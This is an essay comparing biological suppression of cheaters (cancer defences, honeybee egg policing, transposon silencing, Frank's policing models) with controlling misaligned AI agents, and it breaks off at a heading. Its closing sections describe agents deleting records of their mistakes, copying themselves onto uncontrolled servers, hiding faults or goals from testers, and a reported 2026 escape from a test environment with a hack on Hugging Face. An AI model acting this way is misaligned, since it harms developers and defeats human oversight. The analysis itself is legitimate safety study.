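# Where the comparison between biological cheater suppression and policing misaligned AI agents breaks down

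## How do bodies, insect colonies and genomes hold cheaters down?

Most living things are made of smaller parts that can also reproduce or copy themselves. An animal is made of cells, a honeybee colony of bees, and a genome (an organism's full set of DNA) of genes. These parts depend on one another, but one can sometimes leave more copies of itself by breaking a rule its group depends on. Evolutionary biologists call such a part a cheater. A skin cell can keep dividing after its neighbours have stopped, a worker bee can lay her own eggs instead of rearing the queen's, and a stretch of DNA can insert extra copies of itself elsewhere in the genome.

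"Cheating" here does not imply intention. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) define it as the breakdown of shared rules in a way that gives the cheating cell an advantage, and they do not mean a strategy that evolved for cheating. A "rule" is only what cells of that kind ordinarily do because of the genes they carry.

Policing is action by members of a group, or by the group's machinery, that removes a cheater or cancels its gain. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, a paper on ants, bees and wasps, uses the term more narrowly, for members who collectively prevent individuals from acting in their own selfish interests. The wider sense also includes policing by immune cells and molecules, and anything that polices is an enforcer. Cancelling the gain can be enough, as when a bee eats another bee's egg, which leaves the layer unharmed but prevents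 her from having a son from that egg.

### Cells

The cells of an animal descend from a single fertilised egg and cooperate largely by limiting their own growth and survival. Most divide rarely or never, and many die when signalled to. Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. Aktipis and colleagues reviewed reports of tumours and tumour-like growths in each lineage. They sort cellular cooperation into five kinds and match each with the way cancer disrupts it.

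| Kind of cooperation | In a healthy body | In a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in dividing | Apart from stem cells, their immediate descendants and a few regenerating tissues, cells keep strict limits on division | Cells multiply without control |
| Controlled death | Infected, malformed or surplus cells kill themselves | Cells survive when they should die |
| Division of labour | Cells specialise for the work of their tissue | Cells specialise wrongly or not at all |
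| Sharing of resources | Oxygen and nutrients reach all cells through a common transport system | Tumours draw new blood vessels towards themselves and consume more than their share |
| Upkeep of the surroundings | Cells clear waste and maintain the protein scaffold between them | Cells destroy the scaffold and invade neighbouring tissue |

A survey of multicellular life found cells failing to specialise in every form it covered. The survey suggests that cancer biologists underrate this failure, since the standard list of cancer's "hallmarks" leaves it out, even though pathologists grade the severity of tumours by how much specialisation remains. The evidence is patchy outside mammals. Some older reports of tumours in invertebrates are disputed, and later zoologists dismissed one in a sea cucumber as an odd outgrowth of the gut.

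Most cancers begin with damage to DNA or errors in copying it, and the body has several defences that act in a rough order. The first is repair, which runs continuously. Enzymes cut out damaged or mismatched letters of the DNA and fill the gap, usually by copying the intact opposite strand. They fix the great majority of faults, and a cell repaired in time does not become a cheater.

If DNA damage outlasts the first attempt at repair, sensor proteins activate a protein called p53, which switches on other genes. One of those genes makes a protein that blocks the enzymes driving the cell towards its next division. This halts the cell's progress and gives the repair enzymes more time.

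If the damage persists, p53 also switches on genes whose products make holes in the cell's mitochondria, the compartments that supply its energy. Proteins leak out and activate enzymes that cut the cell apart, and neighbouring cells absorb the remains. This self-destruction is called apoptosis. Some damaged cells instead enter senescence, in which they stay alive but never divide again. Aktipis and colleagues describe redundant checks on cell division, and mechanisms that automatically trigger apoptosis or senescence when a cell merely starts to divide out of turn.

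The immune system can still stop a cell that gets past all of this. Body cells continually display fragments of their own proteins on their surface. Immune cells called T cells inspect these fragments and can kill a cell if its fragments are abnormal, as they often are in mutated cells.

These defences can overlap. Repair continues during arrest, and immune cells can act before apoptosis has failed. The review *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) describes two further defences. Many mutations that push blood stem cells towards a tumour also make those cells more likely to turn into a type that no longer divides, so healthy stem cells replace the mutant line. Tissues can also squeeze clumps of cancerous cells out of the layer where they are growing.

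Repair, arrest and apoptosis all happen inside the suspect cell. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement, in which the cell carries the machinery that destroys it and its genes make cheating harmful to the cell itself. They suggest that such machinery may explain why elephants die of cancer less often than humans, despite having far more cells in which it could start. Elephants have several copies of the p53 gene where humans have one, and their cells undergo apoptosis at a much higher rate after DNA damage.

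Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, argues that every large cooperative system needs redundant layers of checks, even one whose members are genetically identical or nearly so, such as the cells of a body. She also argues that suppression becomes more elaborate and uses more resources as the group grows.

### Honeybee colonies

A honeybee colony has one queen and up to 50,000 workers, nearly all of them her daughters. Workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries, and unfertilised bee eggs develop into males, so a worker can have sons. She would seem to benefit from doing so. Biologists measure kinship by relatedness, which is how much more likely two individuals are to share a gene than two drawn at random from the population. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son, who is her brother.

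Yet hardly any males are workers' sons. In 1989 the entomologist Kirk Visscher measured the share in colonies whose queen carried two copies of a recessive gene for a pale body and had mated only with males of normal colour. All of the queen's sons were pale, while half of the workers' sons had the normal colour, so any male of normal colour had to be a worker's son. This let Visscher screen thousands of males by eye. About one male in a thousand came from a worker, according to Ratnieks's University of Sussex lecture *Male Production*.

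Francis Ratnieks had proposed an explanation the year before: workers prevent each other from reproducing. A queen can bully her workers or eat their eggs in a small nest, as bumblebee queens do, but one queen could not watch tens of thousands of workers. Workers could watch each other, because the number of potential enforcers rises with the number of potential cheaters. Kinship also gives them a reason to do it. When a queen mates with many males, most of her workers are half-sisters, and a worker is less closely related to a half-sister's son than to a brother.

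Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). They took queen-laid male eggs from colonies with a queen, and worker-laid male eggs from colonies that had lost their queen, where workers lay freely. They used forceps to move the eggs into neighbouring drone cells, the larger comb cells in which bees rear males. They then hung the comb between two frames of developing young in a third colony, which they called the discriminator. A grid that let workers through but not the queen kept her from adding her own eggs. At intervals they took the comb out and checked which eggs were still there.

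In a study of 15 honey bee colonies, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour, while most of the queen-laid eggs beside them remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the workers' eggs. Discussing this result in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) estimated that the bees allow fewer than 1 in 100 worker-laid eggs to develop. He also reported that workers did not distinguish workers' larvae from the queen's, so an egg that survives the three days until it hatches is safe.

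*Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) sums up earlier experiments in which researchers used forceps to transfer eggs into test colonies. The bees killed about 98 percent of the worker-laid eggs and about 50 percent of the queen-laid ones. These experiments are good evidence that workers discriminate between the two kinds of egg, but poor evidence of how often they make mistakes, because forceps may harm an egg or remove whatever marks it as the queen's, and most of the test colonies were unrelated to the egg-layers. When Kärcher and Ratnieks followed queen-laid eggs that nobody had moved, over two of the three days of the egg stage, workers removed 9.6 percent of those in drone cells and 4.1 percent of those in worker cells. The queen refilled most of the emptied cells within three days.

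A rival explanation is that workers' eggs are of lower quality and the bees remove eggs that are dying. Ratnieks and Visscher found no difference in hatching between workers' and queens' eggs, but other researchers' comparisons have disagreed with theirs and with each other. It is also unclear how the bees tell the eggs apart. Ratnieks suggested that the queen marks her eggs with a chemical as she lays them.

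In 1996, Visscher tested whether workers in ordinary colonies have mostly stopped laying eggs, or still lay them and other workers eat them. Without transplanting any eggs, he collected 1,962 newly laid male eggs from four full-sized colonies and looked for a form of an enzyme that the colony's queen lacked. Of the eggs that had been in the comb for up to two hours, 8 of 413 could not have been the queen's. Of those left overnight, for up to 16 hours, 4 of 1,549 could not have been hers. After he corrected for workers whose enzymes matched the queen's, the estimated shares laid by workers were 2.75 percent and 0.29 percent.

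Those are the shares that remained after policing had begun. To work back to the share at laying, Visscher timed how fast workers' eggs disappeared, and found that a constant fraction r of the remaining eggs went in each minute, with r about 0.026. At that rate half of them are gone in under half an hour. If workers lay their eggs evenly over a period of T minutes, the fraction still present at the end is

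P = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

which comes to about 0.31 for two hours and 0.04 for sixteen. Dividing 2.75 percent by 0.31 gives about 9 percent, and dividing 0.29 percent by 0.04 gives about 7. So workers laid something like 7 percent of the male eggs and ended up with about 0.1 percent of the adult males. The estimate rests on twelve eggs, and Visscher's own range runs from 4 to 14 percent. The removal rate must also fall off at some point, because at 0.026 a minute for three days no worker's egg would ever hatch. Still, two samples with very different exposure gave nearly the same answer, and that is some reassurance.

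Only about one worker in 10,000 lays these eggs, or three or four bees in a colony of the size studied. Visscher called the situation a stalemate. Cooperation in the hive depends on a continuing contest in which some workers lay eggs and others remove them. Ratnieks lists reports of workers eating workers' eggs in three species of honeybee, seven of wasp and four of ant.

### Genomes

A cell normally copies each stretch of DNA once before it divides. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can also move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, and so raise their own numbers without doing anything for the organism. Some insertions land in the middle of a working gene and break it. Transposable elements occur in all domains of life, and Ågren and colleagues estimate that they make up around half of the human genome, though most of those copies are old and can no longer move.

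Cells cannot easily delete all their mobile elements, but they can keep them from acting, and much of this silencing relies on small RNAs. RNA is the working copy that a cell makes of a gene, which it usually reads to build a protein. To move, an element needs its own protein to do the cutting and inserting, so the cell must first make RNA from the element. Silencing interferes at this stage. Biologists understand the process best in the egg- and sperm-producing tissues of flies, where it works as follows.

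1. An active element jumps about, and sooner or later a copy lands in one of certain regions of the genome that are already full of the remains of old elements.
2. The cell makes long RNAs from such a region and chops them into pieces some 23 to 30 letters long. Some pieces now match the new element.
3. Each piece attaches to a protein of a family called Piwi and serves it as a guide. Where the guide meets an RNA with the matching sequence, the two pair up and the protein cuts that RNA, so the cell cannot build the element's protein from it.
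4. The cut RNA yields further guides. The more RNA an active element produces, the more guides against it accumulate.
5. Some Piwi proteins carry their guides into the nucleus, where they find the element as the cell is reading it and bring in enzymes that pack the DNA so tightly that reading stops.

The fly's defence thus needs only a piece of the element's own sequence in the right part of the genome, not a general test for harmful DNA. Mothers also pass guides to their offspring in the egg, so a young fly is protected before it makes its own guides.

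That last step explains a puzzle that led to the discovery of one of these elements. In the 1970s geneticists noticed that some crosses between strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* gave defective offspring. This happened when the father carried a transposable element, now known as the P element, and the mother came from a strain without it. Her eggs held no matching guides, so the father's P elements moved freely in the offspring. The same cross with the sexes reversed gave healthy flies. Ågren and colleagues report that American populations of the fly, which the element had only recently invaded, evolved small-RNA silencing of it in less than 40 years. When the element later entered a sister species, *Drosophila simulans*, several strains of that species were soon able to silence it too.

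Species can evolve the same defence against engineered selfish genes. A gene drive is an engineered element that spreads through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, for instance to make mosquitoes worse carriers of malaria. According to Ågren and colleagues, a key worry among researchers is how easily the target species evolves genes that suppress the drive. The most promising designs are those in which something constrains suppression, or in which the drive harms its host so little that suppressing it brings little benefit.

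### How widespread enforcement is

Ågren and colleagues use a broader term than policing. Enforcement, for them, is an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance, and the alliance may join different species. Their formal definition takes one member of the alliance, the focal actor, and adds up the selfishness it experiences from its partners:

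y(a) = Σ βᵢ(a) · zᵢ(a)

Here zᵢ is how selfishly partner i behaves, βᵢ is how much that partner's behaviour matters to the focal actor, and a is how much the focal actor invests in enforcement. If y falls as a rises, the actor is enforcing cooperation. There are two ways to lower y, which Ågren and colleagues call partner choice and partner manipulation. Suppose an animal has ten equally important partners, one wholly selfish (z = 1) and the others not selfish at all (z = 0), so that y is 0.1. With partner choice, it drops the selfish partner, which lowers y to zero. With partner manipulation, it changes that partner's behaviour, say from 1 to 0.2, which lowers y to 0.02. Apoptosis counts as partner choice because it removes the offending cell from the partnership. Silencing a transposable element counts as manipulation because the element stays in the genome but stops moving.

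With this definition, they find enforcement at every level of biological organisation. Most complex cells inherit their mitochondria from only one parent, a pattern that may have evolved to stop rival lines of mitochondria from competing within a cell. Legumes send more nutrients to the root nodules whose bacteria supply them with nitrogen. In some stingless bees, larvae can choose to develop as queens. About a fifth of the females do so, and the workers kill them as they emerge.

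The bobtail squid may be the most interesting case for applying the lesson elsewhere. It houses glowing bacteria in a special organ and uses their light to hunt and hide. The squid and bacteria are not kin, and each generation of squid picks up its bacteria from the sea rather than inheriting them. The squid has several mechanisms that let in the right species and promote light production once it is inside, and these appear to eliminate nearly all selfish behaviour among the bacteria. Ågren and colleagues conclude that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single organism, though in this case the squid controls the organ, the food and which bacteria get in.

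They also built mathematical models, each for one kind of system, such as early self-copying molecules or simple multicellular organisms, to check that the pattern did not just reflect which systems biologists had studied. Without enforcement, selfish variants spread in every model and damaged the group. When enforcement could evolve, it did so in every model over a wide range of conditions, though a high fitness cost made it rarer or less effective.

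They accept that other things also limit conflict and sometimes matter more than enforcement. Family ties do much to limit it in bodies and in the first insect societies, and some conflicts end on their own. Enforcement also fails at times, at every level they survey. They concede that their examples come from systems where researchers looked for it, which could make it seem more common than it is, but they think the bias may also run the other way, because enforcement that works perfectly is hard to detect. Their conclusion is broad partly because they define enforcement broadly. They count a flower shaped so that only pollinators can reach the nectar as an enforcer. Counting only cases where group members act against a cheat among them would give a shorter list, although cells, bees and genomes would all still be on it.

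### AI agents and the claim about them

Some writers have looked to these successes for ideas about how to deal with artificial intelligence. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training that anyone with the file can copy exactly. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, some memory, and some freedom to choose how to proceed. Each running copy is an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. A misaligned agent pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject, unlike an agent that tries to do what its user wants but makes mistakes. Developers cannot yet guarantee that no agent will be misaligned, so it matters whether a large system of agents can tolerate a few that are. The hopeful claim is that it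 can, because if most agents behave as people intend, they, along with monitoring programs and human overseers, could find the misaligned minority and stop it or cancel its gains, much as worker bees eat the eggs that a few other workers lay.

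## Under what conditions does biological policing evolve and last?

Policing takes an enforcer's time or energy, or exposes it to risk, while the benefit goes to the whole group, including members that did no policing. A worker bee that never ate other workers' eggs would still benefit when her sisters did. Natural selection must still favour enforcers, and how it can do so determines where policing evolves and whether it lasts.

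### Frank's model

Much of the theory starts from a model by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (1995), Frank asked why parasites did not ruin the first cells by taking the group's benefits without contributing. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) explains the argument again more slowly, because correspondence had shown some confusion about it.

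The population in the model consists of many separate groups. Each individual has a level of selfishness z, meaning how hard it competes with its neighbours for the group's resources, and z̄ is the average level in its group. Its success w is its share of the group's output times that output:

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

Group output falls from 1 to 0 as average selfishness, z, rises from 0 to 1. If ten individuals all have z = 0.4, each has a success of 0.6. If one of them moves to 0.6, the average rises to 0.42, that individual's success rises to 0.83, and the others' falls to 0.55. Selfishness spreads because it raises the individual's own success, even though it lowers everyone else's.

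How far it spreads depends on relatedness, r, which in Frank's model measures how much the group's average selfishness rises when one member's selfishness rises by one unit. In a group of clones, all members change together, so r is 1. In a group of N strangers, r is 1/N rather than zero, because each individual counts as part of its own group.

Suppose a member becomes more selfish by a small amount δ, so that its group's average rises by rδ. Its share grows by the fraction (1 − r)δ/z, and the group's output shrinks by the fraction rδ/(1 − z). Selfishness stops rising when the gain and the loss cancel:

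(1 − r)/z = r/(1 − z), which gives z = 1 − r

By then everyone is equally selfish, so each member gets an equal share and has a success of 1 − z, which equals r. With a relatedness of 0.5, selfishness settles at 0.5 and the group loses half its output. A group of ten unrelated members has r = 0.1 and loses nine-tenths of its output.

Frank then adds a second trait, a, which is how much an individual invests in policing. The group's average investment, ā, is the fraction of competition that policing suppresses, and c is the cost of each unit invested:

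w = (ā − ca + (1 − ā) z/z̄) × (1 − (1 − ā) z̄)

Members divide the fraction ā of the resources equally and compete for the rest, and only the unpoliced part of their selfishness damages the group. To find out when policing can get started, Frank puts one rare policing mutant into a population that has none. The mutant invests a. Some of its groupmates are relatives with the same gene, so the group's average investment is ra. Everyone still has z = 1 − r, which makes the shares equal, and the first bracket reduces to 1 − ca. The second bracket works out at r(1 + a(1 − r)). The mutant's success is therefore

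w = r (1 − ca)(1 + a(1 − r))

while everyone else in the population gets r. When a is small, the mutant does better if c < 1 − r.

With a relatedness of 0.5, a little policing spreads if it costs less than half a unit of success per unit invested. A mutant that goes straight to full policing (a = 1) at a cost of 0.1 raises its group's output from 0.5 to 0.75, gives up a tenth of its own portion, and ends with 0.675. The limit is stricter for large mutations than for small ones, and at a = 1 and r = 0.5 the cost has to be below a third.

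### Clones and strangers

The condition c < 1 − r means that low relatedness favours policing, a result Frank called surprising. Clones gain nothing from policing because they are not selfish. Less related members lose more to competition, so a policer can recover more.

The result for strangers depends on how Frank's formula treats the cost of policing. It multiplies that cost by the group's output, so a policer in a ruined group gives up almost nothing. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (El Mouden, West and Gardner, 2010) drops this assumption and finds that selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. A rough calculation shows why. If the policer pays a fixed amount ca out of its final success, however poor its group is, the mutant gets r(1 + a(1 − r)) − ca, which beats r only if c < r(1 − r). This is a simplification and not the paper's own model, but it also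 favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

| Relatedness r | Output lost without policing | Highest cost if it shrinks with output (Frank) | Highest cost if it is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clones) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 (ten strangers) | 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 (a hundred strangers) | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When policing lowers the policer's fitness by a fixed amount, a group of a hundred unrelated individuals favors policing almost as little as a group of clones. The unrelated group has plenty of selfishness to suppress, but the policer gets back only about a hundredth of what it saves. Whether this assumption fits a real case depends on what policing uses up. An animal that risks injury in a fight faces the full risk even if its group is poor, whereas a bee that eats an egg loses very little in any group. El Mouden and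 colleagues also found that large groups and competition among relatives work against policing, and concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought.

*The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) tracked individual genes through families of full and half siblings. Higher relatedness directly helped a gene for policing, because more of the benefit went to other carriers. But lower relatedness made selfishness more common, which raised the value of suppressing it. When selfishness and policing influenced each other, this second effect could outweigh the first, so that less related groups favoured more policing. Wasps fit this pattern, since the species whose colony members are least related have the most policing.

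Animal bodies seem to be an exception. Their cells are nearly clones, yet they have several layers of defence against cheating, described in the previous section. Ågren and colleagues explain this by mutation. Rapid division keeps producing cells that no longer share the cooperative traits of the rest, so even a clonal group contains some conflict. High relatedness also allows a kind of enforcement that could not evolve among unrelated cells. A damaged cell that kills itself leaves no offspring, so selection can favour the genes for self-destruction only because the surviving cells carry them too.

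Honeybee workers benefit from policing in yet another way. A worker that eats another worker's egg mainly changes whose sons the colony raises, and need not increase how many it raises. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out when this benefits her. On the scale used earlier, a worker's relatedness to the queen's son is 1/4, and her relatedness to another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4n), where n is the effective number of males the queen mated with. (Frank's figures are double these because he uses a different scale.) If the queen mated once, the other worker's son is the closer relative, at 3/8, and policing does not benefit the worker. With two matings the values are equal, and with more than two she does better by eating the egg. With ten, her relatedness to the other worker's son falls to 0.15. The comparison assumes that each worker's son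 takes the place of one of the queen's.

Workers produce many of the males in some species whose queens mate once, but few in species whose queens mate many times. According to Ågren and colleagues, a distinct worker caste seems to have evolved only in species whose queens mated once, and multiple mating came later, in lineages that already had workers. Close kinship apparently gave rise to these societies, and policing partly replaced it in holding them together once kinship had weakened.

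### How policing lasts

A trait that can spread when rare may not last once it is common, but policing does last in Frank's original model. Once it can invade, it evolves towards complete suppression of competition within the group. Selfishness also rises, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], because individuals must compete harder to gain anything from the little competition that remains. For ten strangers (r = 0.1) and a policing cost c of 0.1, this comes to 10, while a level of 1 is enough to destroy an unpoliced group. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure does no harm until someone brings it to the surface. If policing failed suddenly, the group would be far worse off than one that had never had any.

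This build-up happens only if competing does not itself reduce an individual's fitness. When Frank adds such a reduction to his model, selfishness first rises with policing and then falls, since individuals lose fitness on efforts that policing cancels. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) show in *When Resistance Is Useless* that policing can remove the incentive to be selfish altogether. Consistent with this, Ågren and colleagues report that among related bees, wasps and ants, fewer workers develop their ovaries in species whose workers remove other workers' eggs more effectively. Effective policing may also explain why honeybee workers rarely lay eggs.

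El Mouden and colleagues add that if policing cannot fully repair the damage that selfishness does, full policing never evolves and some cheating remains. They also found that policing survives under a wider range of conditions than those in which it can first evolve. A species can therefore keep a system of policing that could not evolve again if it were lost.

Members of a group also tend to divide the burden unequally. In Frank's model, individuals have different amounts of resources and can adjust their policing. At equilibrium, an individual with α more than the average puts α/c more into policing. If c is 0.1 and half the group has 7.5 percent more than the average while the other half has 7.5 percent less, the stronger half does all the policing. Everyone ends up equally successful, because the strong put their whole surplus into policing. Ågren and colleagues similarly argue that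 enforcement takes few of the enforcer's resources when power is uneven. The enforcer may be one strong party, such as the bobtail squid, or a majority acting against a few.

Some policing brings no immediate return at all. Expelling a cheater is dangerous, and the benefit comes later, if it comes. Frank models this in two periods. Cooperators give up a fraction d of their payoff in order to cooperate, and in the first period they can also pay to expel selfish members. Those who remain share the second period, which counts K times as much as the first. Expulsion can spread from nothing when

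c < K(d − r) / (1 − d)

With d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, selection favors expulsion up to a cost of 0.125 if the two periods count equally, and up to 0.5 if the second counts four times as much. If there is no second period, K is 0 and selection never favors expulsion, so this kind of policing evolves only when enforcers will stay with the group they protect.

Enforcers also face free riders. Within a group, a member that cooperates but leaves the expelling to others does better than one that does both. Enforcers persist because groups with more of them do better than groups with fewer. In Brandvain and Wade's model, selection within families favours selfishness and works against policing, while selection between families does the reverse. The selection between families against selfishness is exactly twice as strong among full siblings as among half siblings.

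The two forces can also balance, so that police and non-police coexist indefinitely. New mutations could eventually carry such a population towards the state Frank predicts, but this takes on the order of 1/(mutation rate)² generations. If a suitable mutation arises once in 100,000 copies, that is ten billion generations, and Brandvain and Wade note that few species last long enough for that. A living species may therefore have much weaker policing than the best available to it. Brandvain and Wade also found that the most selfish individuals were as likely as any others to carry the gene for policing, so an enforcer may itself be a cheater.

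Frank's formula also assumes that cheaters are rivals. In the group of ten above, when a second member moves to 0.6, the first cheater's success falls from 0.83 to 0.76 because the two compete for the same share. In the model, cheaters cannot combine against the enforcers or disguise themselves so that policing falls mostly on the innocent.

### Keeping cheaters rare

Even good policing can fail if cheaters appear too fast. Suppose s new cheaters arise in each generation and each existing cheater leaves m successors on average. If m is below 1, the number of cheaters settles at s/(1 − m). With s = 10 and m = 0.5, there are 20 cheaters at any time. Harsher policing that cuts m to 0.1 lowers the number to about 11, while halving s with m still at 0.5 lowers it to 10. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, a paper on software agents that copy themselves, Cadotte (2026) shows that the total can grow without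 limit even though each line of rule-breakers is dying out, as long as the population that produces them keeps growing.

Several features of how organisms are built affect s or m before any enforcer acts. The best known is the bottleneck, which occurs because most animals and plants begin as a single cell. Suppose one in a hundred of the parent's cells carries a mutation that makes it cheat. If each offspring started from ten of those cells chosen at random, almost one in ten offspring would contain a cheater, usually surrounded by cooperators it could exploit. If each starts from one cell, 99 in 100 have no cheater. The remaining one consists entirely of cheaters, with no cooperators to exploit, and probably dies. The bottleneck therefore removes most of the cheaters that built up during the parent's life, and the few that get through gain nothing by cheating.

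Starting each new body from a single cell does not prevent mutations as the body grows, but it appears to be close to a requirement for complex life. Ågren and colleagues report that organisms unable to live as single cells have evolved only where groups form from one clone. Some termites similarly pass only one strain of the fungus they farm from one generation to the next, which biologists think may limit conflict between strains.

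Many animals also set aside their germline, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. Frank credits Leo Buss, who argued in 1987 that this split controls competition between lines of cells. Without it, a mutant line could gain by producing more than its share of the eggs or sperm, even at some cost to the body. After the split, a line of skin or liver cells can pass on its genes only by helping the body to reproduce, since the body's germline carries nearly the same genes. A liver tumour may kill the animal, but the tumour's mutations die too, and tumours in the next generation have to start again from normal cells.

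The early germline thus blocks cheaters from spreading to the next generation but does little to protect an animal that already has one. It is also not essential. Plants form their reproductive cells late, from tissues that have been growing throughout the plant's life, yet harmful cancers seem to be rarer in plants than in animals. Nobody knows why, but Ågren and colleagues mention rigid cell walls, cells that cannot move around, and plants' modular structure as possible explanations.

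Limits on cell division work mainly by reducing the supply of potential cheaters. Each division is another chance to miscopy DNA, and a mutant needs further divisions to multiply. Many tissues that renew themselves keep a small number of long-lived stem cells, whose daughters divide a limited number of times and then stop. If a daughter cell doubles ten times, one stem-cell division yields 1,024 working cells. Of the 1,024 divisions involved, 1,023 occur in cells the body will soon discard, along with most of the copying errors. To last, a cheater must arise in the stem line or acquire a mutation that removes the limit.

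Shared fate is the condition in which a part can leave descendants only if the whole survives and reproduces. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats it as the mark of a new kind of individual, formed when previously independent things become parts that depend on the same whole to reproduce. Unrelated partners, such as the microbes that merged to form the complex cell, have to align their reproductive interests and acquire a joint form of inheritance. A part that can spread without its host reproducing, as the contagious facial tumours of Tasmanian devils do, can gain from killing its host.

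The inheritance of chromosomes is a clear case of shared fate that policing has strengthened. An animal passes on one chromosome from each pair to an offspring. If both have an even chance, a chromosome can leave more copies only if the animal has more offspring. Some genes cheat by getting into more than half of the eggs or sperm, and the chromosomes that carry them often carry other, harmful genes too. Those harmful genes also hurt genes elsewhere in the genome, so selection favours any that suppress the cheat. The biologist Egbert Leigh likened this to a "parliament of genes" in which the majority stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest.

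Ågren and colleagues argue that shared fate is a much weaker safeguard than many biologists suppose. Genes in one cell share its fate, but a small amount of horizontal transfer (the movement of genes between organisms that are not parent and offspring) is enough to favour selfish DNA. Sex weakens the safeguard further by giving selfish elements access to new family lines in every generation. In their model of early self-copying molecules, sharing a cell produced little cooperation by itself, but it gave the molecules enough common interest for enforcement to evolve, and enforcement then led to cooperation. An enforcer as powerful as the squid can secure cooperation even without shared inheritance.

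Selection between groups preserves good enforcement over long periods. Mutations damage the genes for repair or silencing just as they damage others, and selection within a single body or colony does not reliably favour the copies that still work. Enforcement therefore lasts only if groups with damaged enforcement leave fewer daughter groups than their rivals. This requires many groups that differ in how well they control cheaters, and daughters that inherit those differences. Selection between groups can be slow or weak. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over one class of transposable elements, which have multiplied until they take up more DNA than the entire genome of some related species, yet the species survives.

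### The conditions

Together, the models and cases suggest seven conditions that favour biological policing. Few systems meet all of them, but meeting one strongly can make up for meeting another weakly.

1. Cheaters share the fate of the group they harm. This limits their spread, and gives the other members something to gain from policing.
2. Inheritance passes through a narrow channel. A single-cell start clears out most of the cheaters that have accumulated, and an early germline keeps new ones from reaching the next generation.
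3. Copying is slow and limited. Fewer divisions mean a smaller supply of cheaters, and enforcers have more time to catch each one before it multiplies.
4. Cheaters are few and compete with one another. They cannot pool their efforts to spread, and the majority can hold them down.
5. Enforcers can recognise cheaters, and cheaters cannot easily evade or corrupt them. Otherwise policing costs as much as before and no longer slows the spread.
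6. Policing is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and enough of the saving returns to the enforcers or their relatives for enforcement to pay.
7. Many groups compete, and those that control their cheaters better leave more daughter groups, which inherit the better controls. This keeps enforcement from decaying over the generations.

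## Is a misaligned AI agent a cheater in the biologist's sense?

The seven conditions all concern cheaters in the biologist's sense, which gain by leaving more copies of themselves. Misaligned AI agents fit that description poorly. An agent can do harm without copying itself, and a fault in a model's weights is present in every instance from the start, whereas cheating cells arise one at a time.

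### Harm without successors

A worker bee that lays an egg is a cheater because the egg might become her son. If her eggs could never hatch, biologists would have no reason to call her one, however much food she wasted on them. An AI agent counts as misaligned because of the goals it pursues, whether or not it copies itself. For example, an agent with access to a company's records might delete the files that show its own mistakes. If the company shut it down that evening, the files would still be gone, even though the agent had left no copies.

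An agent can also reproduce without being misaligned. Cadotte describes a coding agent whose developers let it copy itself so the copies can share a large task. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them, and none of this breaks a rule. Reproduction and misalignment overlap when an agent gains copies by breaking rules, for example by copying itself onto a server its developers do not control, or by hiding a fault from testers so that the developers run thousands of instances of it.

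Cadotte therefore treats reproductive success and human interests as separate quantities. He proves limits on the harm from unauthorised descendants, but a population that reproduces within the rules can still hurt people through its actions or by changing their surroundings. To infer safety from controlled reproduction, a developer needs a further premise about how controlling reproduction affects safety.

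In biology, the harm a cheater does usually grows with the number of its descendants. One cancerous cell does almost no damage, while a tumour a centimetre across can contain around a billion cells, which takes about thirty doublings from a single cell. Enforcers that stop a cheater from multiplying therefore prevent most of the harm, and they can miss a few cheaters without much harm, as honeybees miss the occasional egg laid by a worker. An AI agent with the right passwords may do all its damage in one run, before anyone has a reason to count its copies, so its enforcer has to recognise the harmful act and block it.

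Effective policing also removes a worker bee's incentive to lay eggs, but an agent whose goal has nothing to do with copying itself has no such reproductive incentive. Developers can imitate the effect by training a model on its failed attempts, but the model might learn to hide its goal instead of giving it up.

Some writers doubt that today's AI systems have goals of their own. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that change with the context. A moth with misleading wing markings intends nothing, but its genes become more common if the markings work. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake in deception, because its spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He concludes that models produce only the appearance of deception, much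 as a model might declare its love in a romantic story. According to *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, apparent self-preservation in AI systems is also best explained as mimicry of behaviour in their training data.

This is a good reason not to call a deployed model a cheater, but it is much less reassuring about harm. Boudry accepts that a system that mimics deceptive people can be worrying enough. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay called this functional self-preservation. That description is open to question, but the break-in did damage whether or not the agents had any stake in surviving.

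### The same fault in every instance

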